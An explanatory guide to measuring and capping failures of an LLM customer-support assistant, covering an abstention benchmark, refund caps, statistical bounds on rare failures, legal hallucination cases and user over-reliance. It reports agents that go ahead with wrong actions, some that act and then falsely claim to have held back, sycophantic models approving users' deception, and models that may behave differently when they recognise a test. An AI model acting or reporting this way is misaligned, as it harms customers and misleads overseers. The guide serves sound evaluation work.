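An agent's mistake can change something before anyone reads its reply. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should, using 263 pairs of almost identical tasks in simulated systems. One task in each pair contains a single change that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two contradictory records. The agent should complete the ordinary task, and refuse or ask a question in the altered one. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

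None of the 17 models reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 managed 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but held back correctly on only 59.1% of those they should have left alone. They were no more cautious when a task would change data than when it only asked for a report. Across all the tasks that called for restraint, the results were:

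- In 59.9% of runs, the agent held back and said so.
- In 17.8%, it took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead without any warning, which left the user with a confident error.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, it went ahead and then claimed to have held back.

The last group is small but especially dangerous. For example, the support assistant might pay a refund and then tell the customer that it couldn't process the request, so the customer asks again and gets paid twice. A grader that reads only the final message would count the first conversation as a correct refusal, so the test has to check the payment record too. In a related failure, seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

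These percentages do not predict how often a deployed agent will fail, because half the tasks contained a reason to stop, far more than in most products. Software also generated the tasks, although three reviewers each judged 94% to 98% of a sample to be well designed. The results are still evidence against a release plan that relies on the agent to notice when it should stop. In the runs where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received that sign from a tool.

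In one task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

### The cap and the failure rate

An account balance, a payment system that rejects refunds above $50, and a login with no access to other customers' records all limit the loss by design, whatever the model does. A low failure rate is a different kind of limit, because the team infers it from past behaviour and it may not hold next week. An instruction never to refund more than $50 is not a limit by design either, because the model may not follow it.

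The calculation for refunds uses both kinds. If the assistant gets 2% of its daily requests wrong, the expected loss is at most

1,000 × 0.02 × $50 = $1,000 a day

The $50 cap is set by design, but the 2% error rate comes from tests and can be wrong. If the true rate is 4%, the expected daily loss doubles to $2,000. The $1,000 figure is also an average. Even if the rate is 2% and errors are independent of each other, about one day in 50 will have 30 or more wrong refunds, which could cost $1,500 or more. If only the cap limited the loss, it could reach $50,000 a day, or more if the payment system can pay the same request twice.

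A daily budget can lower that ceiling, but it has to cover the refunds the company owes. If these normally come to $25,000 a day, a $30,000 budget limits total spending to $5,000 above normal. Wrong refunds could still exceed $5,000, because the assistant could pay customers who aren't owed refunds and refuse customers who are.

Design limits need their own tests, which are easier to write than tests of a model's judgement. The team can bypass the assistant and send the payment system requests for a refund of $51, a second refund on the same order and a refund to a different customer's card. The system should reject all three every time. An auditor should ask for those results before looking at any failure rate.

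### When errors arrive together

The same 2% failure rate can produce very different daily losses. Suppose the assistant makes no mistakes for 49 days, then gets all 1,000 requests wrong on the fiftieth because someone uploaded a faulty policy file. The failure rate over the 50 days is still 2% and the average loss is still $1,000 a day, but the company loses the whole $50,000 in one day. A test on any of the other 49 days would have found no errors.

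LLM products are prone to correlated errors, where one cause produces many errors, because every conversation uses the same model, instructions and documents. By comparison, 50 human support employees are unlikely to all misread the same sentence in the same way on the same day. The team running the product should therefore estimate the loss from a single shared fault as well as the average loss, and set the daily budget at an amount the company could afford to lose.

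### When people rely on a wrong answer

A cap on refunds does not limit the cost of what the assistant tells people. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

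The chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there, and that the company wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

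The sum is small, and the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere or specify what technology the chatbot used. The reasoning still applies directly to a support assistant, because a cap on the chatbot's payments would not have helped. The chatbot paid out nothing, and the loss depended on what the customer bought in reliance on its answer. If 1,000 customers had received the same advice and lost the same amount, the damages would have come to about C$650,000. The error also took a long time to surface. Almost three months after the conversation, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

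Court filings show how a confident error can harm people who never used the AI system. Damien Charlotin, who teaches law in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations to cases that don't exist. The total rose from 712 cases in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 on 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

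The number of cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem overall. Some of the decline could be due to delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 older cases, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. If older cases were still being added months later, the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too. The database also counts only errors that courts noticed, so it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain them.

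Lawyers account for many of these cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 587 involved lawyers and 885 involved people representing themselves. Where the database gave a dollar figure for a lawyer's case, the median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, a figure that can include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties. Nothing in the design of the AI tool limited these losses. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, in which 53% were invented citations, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. Someone who only checks that a case exists will miss the last two kinds.

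Even expert readers can let such errors through. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, describes a law clerk at a federal court in Mississippi who used an AI tool to draft an order blocking a state law. The court issued the order, which cited a case that didn't exist, quoted invented legislative text and relied on statements from fictitious people. In October 2026 an appeals court threw out a later injunction in the lawsuit and moved the case to another judge. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award in April because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In both cases, the parties bore the consequences of an error made by somebody else's tool.

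The team needs a separate limit on what the support assistant can promise. The assistant could quote the approved policy word for word whenever a customer asks about fares, warranties or anything else that might lead to a large purchase. The company could also decide in advance to honour any wrong promise up to a fixed amount, and send questions with more at stake to a person. A link to the correct policy or a warning that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't limit the cost, because the customer may still rely on the answer and the company may still have to pay, as Air Canada did. If the team doesn't know the most a wrong answer on a topic could cost, good eval results are not enough, and a person should review answers on that topic before customers see them.

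## Work out what a clean test result proves about rare failures

The cap on refunds limits the loss regardless of the test results, but the case for letting the assistant delete accounts without approval would depend almost entirely on its failure rate. If the team runs 3,000 test requests and the assistant never deletes an account it shouldn't, its true failure rate could still be high enough for it to delete dozens of accounts a year by mistake.

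### The rule of three

If the assistant wrongly deletes an account in a share *p* of requests, the chance of one correct result is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

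*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is about 3 divided by the number of tests, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests. The company receives 36,500 deletion requests a year (100 a day), so the clean result is compatible with up to 36.5 wrong deletions a year. To show a rate below one a year, the team needs a bound of 1 in 36,500, which takes 3 × 36,500 = 109,500 clean tests. The company would need three years to receive that many real requests.

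Researchers often publish safety results of zero failures without giving an upper bound on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no instance of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model. The upper bound for that result is about 0.11%, or one run in 930.

An assistant can also pass by luck. If its true failure rate is 0.1%, it still has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. A team that tests 20 versions with that failure rate should expect about one to pass.

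The bound also describes a long-run average, while a manager may want to know the chance of getting through next year without any wrong deletion. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked this out for a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of no failure in a further time *t* is

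*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance of getting through another period as long as the first is therefore only 50%. The same reasoning applies to requests as to hours, so after 3,000 clean tests there is a 50% chance that the next 3,000 deletions, a month's worth, will all be correct. The chance of a clean year is under 8%. It rises to 75% after 109,500 clean tests and to 95% after 693,500.

When the tests contain failures, the team can use the exact Clopper-Pearson bound. For large test sets, this amounts to replacing the 3 with 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One wrong deletion in 3,000 tests raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

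A test plan that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. The company's limit of $100 a day in wrong refunds requires a failure rate below 0.2%, so 1,500 clean refund tests would be enough. But an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes all 1,500 tests only 22% of the time. With 10,000 tests, the team can accept up to 12 failures and still have an upper bound below 0.2%, and the same assistant passes 79% of the time. The team should set the number of tests and the number of failures allowed before it starts, because otherwise it can keep testing until the result looks good.

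### How the assumptions can fail

The rule of three holds only if the test cases are a random sample of real requests, the results are independent, the grader recognises every failure, and the released system is the one the team tested. Each row below starts from the same 3,000 clean tests and changes one thing.

| Problem with the 3,000 clean tests | Bound on the failure rate | Wrong deletions a year |
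|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 37 |
| Grader misses 30% of failures | 0.14% | 52 |
| Grader misses half of failures | 0.20% | 73 |
| 100 scenarios in 30 variants each, weakly linked results | 0.39% | 142 |
| The same, but all variants of a scenario pass or fail together | 3.0% | 1,095 |
| Tests leave out a kind of request that makes up 2% of real ones | 2.1% | 766 |

The last row is a worst case because the tests contain no information about the missing 2%, so the assistant could fail on all of those requests. Suppose they come from customers who have two accounts under one email address, and the assistant picks the wrong account a tenth of the time. The company would then delete 73 accounts a year by mistake, twice the supposed maximum, even though the assistant passed every test. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in ordinary software, where a program's reliability depends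 on who uses it and nobody can reliably convert a reliability figure from one setting to another. The best source of test cases is therefore a random sample of past deletion requests. Even that sample won't represent attackers, who choose inputs that make the assistant fail, or show how a model behaves in real use if it can recognise a test.

Clustered cases are harder to notice. Teams often write 100 scenarios and have an LLM reword each one 30 times, which produces 3,000 cases but much less than 3,000 cases' worth of evidence. A common approximation divides the number of cases by

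1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of variants per scenario and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly their results go together. With 30 variants and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 3,000 cases are worth about 770 independent ones. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth 100.

The team can't estimate *ρ* from a clean result, because every scenario has the same perfect score. They could estimate it from an earlier version that failed more often or, more cautiously, count scenarios instead of cases.

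If a task always gives the same result, 30 runs of it provide no more evidence than one. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures how much results vary by using a second result for a random subset of tasks and counting how often the two disagree.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, proposes generalized linear mixed models for such data. These can estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST was responding to evaluations that rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different measures of performance or understate uncertainty. The models should help with refunds, where the tests will contain some failures, but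 they can do little with 3,000 identical passes. Auditors also have no settled standard to apply. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

The bound weakens when the grader misses failures. If the grader catches a share *s* of real failures, a clean report bounds the failure rate at 3 / (*n* × *s*). For deletions, a database check will catch an account that was deleted when it should have been kept. Deciding whether the customer wanted it deleted takes judgement. If a customer writes "close my account for the summer," an LLM grader may misread the request in the same way as the assistant.

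The team can measure *s* by planting known failures among the tests. If the grader catches all 20 planted failures, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of failures like those. Allowing for the ones it might miss raises the bound on the deletion rate only slightly, to 0.12%. If it catches 14 of the 20, its true catch rate could be as low as 49%, and the bound doubles. Missed failures need this test because nobody reads the conversations that the grader passes, whereas a false alarm leads someone to read the conversation and find the mistake.

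*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) concerns LLM graders that can decline cases when unsure. It applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the failures among the cases selected at a given threshold, and proves that the true failure rate stays below the bound with the probability the team chose. The proof assumes the outcomes are independent and share one failure rate, so clustered cases weaken this guarantee too. Someone also has to grade the cases the LLM declines.

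Finally, the team must release the same version it tested. Suppose the assistant fails on test 2,900, the team rewrites an instruction, and the failing case now passes. The 2,899 clean results came from the old version. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a long run without failures afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. A new policy document or a vendor's update to the underlying model raises the same doubt. A team that changes its assistant every two weeks would need to run its 109,500 tests 26 times a year.

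### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers met these limits long before LLMs. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA in the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy on test would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years to produce one expected failure.

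Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't get around this, because testing tends to find the frequent faults early and leave the rare ones. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of the first bug and the sixth. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

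A support assistant is much easier to test than a flight computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second for hours. Butler and Finelli accept that slow systems with fast tests can be an exception. For a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test, they calculate a testing time of 16 days. If a deletion test takes a minute and the support team runs 100 at once, 109,500 tests take about 18 hours. The team's main obstacle is finding 109,500 realistic and independent requests and grading each result correctly.

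Some teams try to avoid the large number of tests by adding a second model that checks the first one's deletions, but it is doubtful that the two models fail independently. If they did, and each went wrong on 0.1% of requests, both would fail together on one request in a million, or once in 27 years. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote 27 versions of one program. Over a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. If the checking model misses half of the first model's wrong deletions because the same ambiguous wording misleads both, about 18 a year get through. The team should therefore test the two models as a single system.

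*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the formula behind the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet was no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires about 96 fatalities. By the same reasoning, a team would need about 3.5 million tests to measure a rate of one wrong deletion a year to within 20%. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a few million miles could provide useful evidence about them.

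A December 2025 post in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that this treats the car as if its mileage were all anyone knew about it. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the writer would ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had. This is a more realistic question, but the earlier confidence needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the team had no prior view of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After five good releases that is 6/7, or 86%, which is much too low to support unreviewed deletions.

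*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, even though another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Importance sampling

Some methods get more information from each test but require a further assumption. Importance sampling tests the cases most likely to fail far more often than they occur in real use, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. Suppose 1% of deletion requests come from customers with two accounts, and the team devotes 1,500 of its 3,000 tests to them. If the assistant fails 15 of those tests, its failure rate for that group is about 1%, which adds 0.01 percentage points to the overall rate, or 3.65 wrong deletions a year. An ordinary sample of 3,000 requests would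 include about 30 from such customers and would probably show no failures among them.

The estimate is right on average as long as the sampling can produce every kind of failure. A single estimate can still be far off if a few heavily weighted failures dominate it. The method also can't rule out failures in situations the team didn't think to test. Even if the other 1,500 tests are all clean, they only put an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate among ordinary deletion requests.

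*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes an automated search for hard cases. The method repeatedly adjusts which benchmark problems it samples, concentrating on those where the model fails, to estimate accuracy as high as 99.999%. The estimate applies to that collection of problems and doesn't transfer to the requests a company's customers make.

Reichherzer and colleagues change the model instead of the cases. Their method, ALE, needs two versions of a model, one from before and one from after training meant to suppress a failure. LLMs write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. ALE calculates how the training shifted those probabilities, then moves them in the opposite direction, past their values before the training, until failures are common. In the paper's main example, a small model has to compare two secret codes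 without leaking information through timing. Two thousand ordinary runs of either version typically produced no failures, but 1,024 runs of the altered model produced 124.

ALE then estimates how fast the failure rate changes along this path and projects it back to the real model:

estimated rate = measured rate × e^(−slope × distance)

The projection assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line over the whole projected range. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate the researchers found by direct counting. One of the other four was too low by a factor of eight. Importance sampling on the same runs did worse wherever the altered model rarely produced the real model's kind of failure, and in one case it gave about 1% of the true rate.

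These are good results for so few graded runs, but they come from one small model writing short pieces of code. ALE also requires the full token probabilities of both versions, which a company that rents its model from a vendor generally can't get. Even with access, a factor of three can mean three wrong deletions a year instead of one.

### Forecasting from the worst cases

A request that passed once may still lead to a failure in 2% of attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, call this figure the request's elicitation probability, and most of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few requests where it is highest. The method has three steps:

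1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every request in the test set, from the model's token probabilities or by running each request many times.
2. Take the ten highest values and fit a line to them on a suitable logarithmic scale.
3. Extend the line to predict how high the worst value will be among many more requests.

If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one request in *n* exceeds, the fitted relationship is

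−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants. Imagine that the team runs each of 1,000 deletion requests 100 times. One request in 100 leads to a wrong deletion at least 1% of the time, and one in 1,000 at least 5% of the time. A single pass through the test set would probably have been clean. But a curve through those two points predicts a worst elicitation probability of about 14% among 10,000 requests, and about 22% among the 36,500 that arrive in a year.

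Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a release look safer than it is. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

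The method produces a forecast with no guaranteed upper limit. It assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that the pattern among the ten worst requests continues far beyond them. Running 1,000 requests 100 times each takes the deletion team 100,000 runs, almost as many as the rule of three requires, but the team needs only 1,000 realistic requests instead of 109,500. The team also learns which requests are the most dangerous and can send similar ones to a person.

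### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control doesn't try to measure how good the assistant is. It sets the threshold for selective answering, or here for deleting accounts without approval, so that the average error stays below a target. The team collects *n* past deletion requests with known correct outcomes and records the assistant's confidence in each. It then finds the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong deletions, *k*, satisfies

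(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target rate

If new requests are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that only chance determines which requests were in the sample and which came later, the probability that the next request ends in a wrong deletion is at most the target. This guarantee doesn't require the model's confidence to be well calibrated. If the confidence scores are poor, the assistant hands more requests to people.

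This guarantee applies to the average over all the samples the team might have drawn, so it is weaker than a 95% bound. With 5,000 past requests and a target of 0.1%, the formula allows four wrong deletions, while a 95% bound would allow only one. The guarantee also fails if customers change, for example after the company opens in a new country.

Like ordinary testing, it needs many examples when the target is very low. A target of one wrong deletion a year requires at least 36,499 past requests with known outcomes, even if the assistant handled all of them correctly. With fewer, no threshold satisfies the formula, and every request goes to a person.

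### Clean tests needed for each target

A refund team can realistically reach its target of 0.2%. A deletion team with 3,000 clean tests can't show that it has met a target of one wrong deletion a year, so a person must still approve deletions. The figures below assume 95% confidence, independent and representative cases, and an unchanged system. They also apply to clean results from live traffic, including a canary release.

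| Target failure rate | Wrong deletions at 100 requests a day | Clean tests, perfect grader | Clean tests, grader catches 70% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 365 a year | 300 | 430 |
| 0.2% | 73 a year | 1,500 | 2,140 |
| 0.1% | 36.5 a year | 3,000 | 4,290 |
| 0.01% | 3.65 a year | 30,000 | 42,900 |
| 1 in 36,500 | 1 a year | 109,500 | 156,400 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 2.7 years | 300,000 | 429,000 |
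| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 27 years | 3,000,000 | 4,290,000 |

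## Find out how many bad outputs users can absorb

If tests show that the assistant answers at most 1% of questions wrongly, whether that rate is acceptable depends on the customers. They can absorb a bad output if they notice it, can correct it easily, and go on trusting the assistant about as much as it deserves. For example, a customer who reads that last week's order arrived in 1997 will see the mistake and ask again, but one who reads the wrong return deadline probably won't notice until it has passed.

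Satisfaction scores don't measure how many bad outputs users can absorb. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on company chatbots and similar tools, cites an experiment in which people choosing cars were more satisfied with an LLM search tool than with ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. People may also like outputs that do harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. It also increased their trust in the model,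 according to the study's 2025 preprint. OpenAI has had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that users rated well.

### Whether users notice a wrong answer

Most participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) thought they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. Experiments that plant wrong answers give much less reason to believe that users can spot errors.

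For the January 2026 preprint *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

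Participants consulted ChatGPT on just over half the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to ChatGPT solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates how many people ChatGPT misled, because some would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. But customers may notice even fewer errors than puzzle-solvers do, because they can't work out something like a return deadline for themselves.

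In another experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without pay or feedback. Customers also have a reason to care about the answer, but they rarely learn so quickly whether it was right.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a similar gap. Participants answered 67% of questions correctly when their AI assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong. When the assistant was wrong, they were slightly more confident, asked follow-up questions less often (29% against 34%) and spent less time on each question (63 seconds against 71). The paper suggests that the wrong answers may have matched what participants already believed. A support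 team therefore can't treat a short conversation with no follow-up questions as evidence that the answer was correct.

The support team can measure how often people like its customers notice errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in an LLM's responses and checked how much of it reached participants' finished work. The team could pay testers to plan a return with an assistant that gives the wrong deadline, then count how many open the policy page, ask again or miss the real one.

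Such tests can also show whether a warning works. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one study they reviewed, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Source citations and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Few studies have tested company chatbots directly, so a team should check whether these results hold for its own product.

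More specific warnings may help. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which people caught more errors after reading descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. But *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach has not fully succeeded. The paper confirms that teachable patterns of failure exist and concludes that success depends on better automated ways of finding them.

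### What users do after they notice

Users who notice an error may trust the system too little afterwards. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments with 2,367 people. Participants predicted the success of business students or ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and could earn money for accuracy. Before choosing to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster, each participant saw the past performance of the model, the human, both or neither.

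The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every experiment. Their errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the student task and 90% to 97% larger on the airline task. Even so, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. In the first experiment, their average confidence in the model was 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.04 among people who had seen no results. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in the human.

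Dietvorst's participants saw the true outcome after each forecast, so they couldn't miss the model's errors, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's. Learning about errors doesn't always turn people against a system. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with pay and feedback, participants who received both also followed correct advice more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%. The design doesn't show whether the pay or the feedback made the difference.

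A company can prepare users for mistakes. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) tested three ways of doing this with an email assistant that looks for meeting requests: stating its accuracy, showing examples of how it works, and letting users adjust its decisions. According to Mohanty's (2020) summary of the paper, all three preserved satisfaction. Users also judged false alarms and missed requests differently when overall accuracy was the same. A support team should likewise ask customers separately about wrong answers and needless handovers to staff.

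How a company corrects a mistake also affects users' trust. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot that corrected itself changed people's beliefs as effectively as a correction from a webpage or another chatbot, and only self-correction preserved the chatbot's credibility. Some participants still trusted it less than before. If the support team discovers that the assistant gave out a wrong deadline, the assistant could send the correction itself. The team should fix the cause first, because otherwise the correction would preserve users' trust in an assistant that could repeat the mistake.

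### When checking is cheap, and when it is not

A programmer who accepts a code suggestion can find out within seconds whether it compiles (whether the computer can translate it into a program it can run). But code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, such as charge a customer twice. A person editing a draft email can correct mistakes before anyone else reads it, if they know the facts.

People are more willing to use an imperfect system when they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict students' results on a mathematics test and let them choose to use a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts. Participants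 who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles moved the forecasts by less than five on average. Adjusting a forecast is roughly like editing a draft, but the study measured acceptance, so it doesn't show that people find the errors.

Medical advice is much harder for a layperson to check. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

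Some participants left out important symptoms, and some models gave misleading answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed afterwards, 38.7% were correct, so they could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

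These models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The result still matters for testing, because LLMs playing the patients did better than real people and only weakly predicted how real people would do. A support team that tests with simulated customers should repeat some of the tests with real customers.

Legal answers are also hard to check. Citations may help, but *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that LLMs can misrepresent the sources they cite. Even specialist legal tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinate. A lawyer can read the cited case and judge whether it supports the claim, but a customer may have to pay someone to do that.

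### An error budget for wrong answers

Teams that operate software often agree on an error budget, which is the number of failures they will allow before they stop new releases. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service that aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully. If it receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds its budget, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and treat fixing the cause as a high priority.

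The support team could set a budget for the assistant's wrong answers as follows, with invented costs:

1. **Count the conversations.** Without refunds and deletions, which need their own limits, there are 18,900 a day, or 529,200 in four weeks.
2. **Estimate the cost of a wrong answer.** Suppose a wrong answer costs $5 if the customer notices it and $30 if not, and testers notice 20% of them. The average cost is 0.2 × $5 + 0.8 × $30 = $25.
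3. **Choose an acceptable total.** If the company accepts $70,000 of harm every four weeks, the budget is $70,000 ÷ $25 = 2,800 wrong answers, or 0.53% of conversations.

If clearer links to the policy raised the share of errors that customers notice to 50%, the average cost would fall to $17.50 and the budget would rise to 4,000 wrong answers. The company can therefore use a less accurate assistant if customers catch a larger share of its mistakes.

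Wrong answers are harder to count than failed requests, which a server can record automatically. Suppose staff read a random 200 conversations a day, or 5,600 in four weeks. If the assistant had used up its error budget, that sample would contain about 30 errors. But a sample with 30 errors is consistent with a true total between about 1,900 and 4,000. To be 95% confident that the assistant is within budget, staff can accept no more than 20 errors in the sample, assuming they recognise every one.

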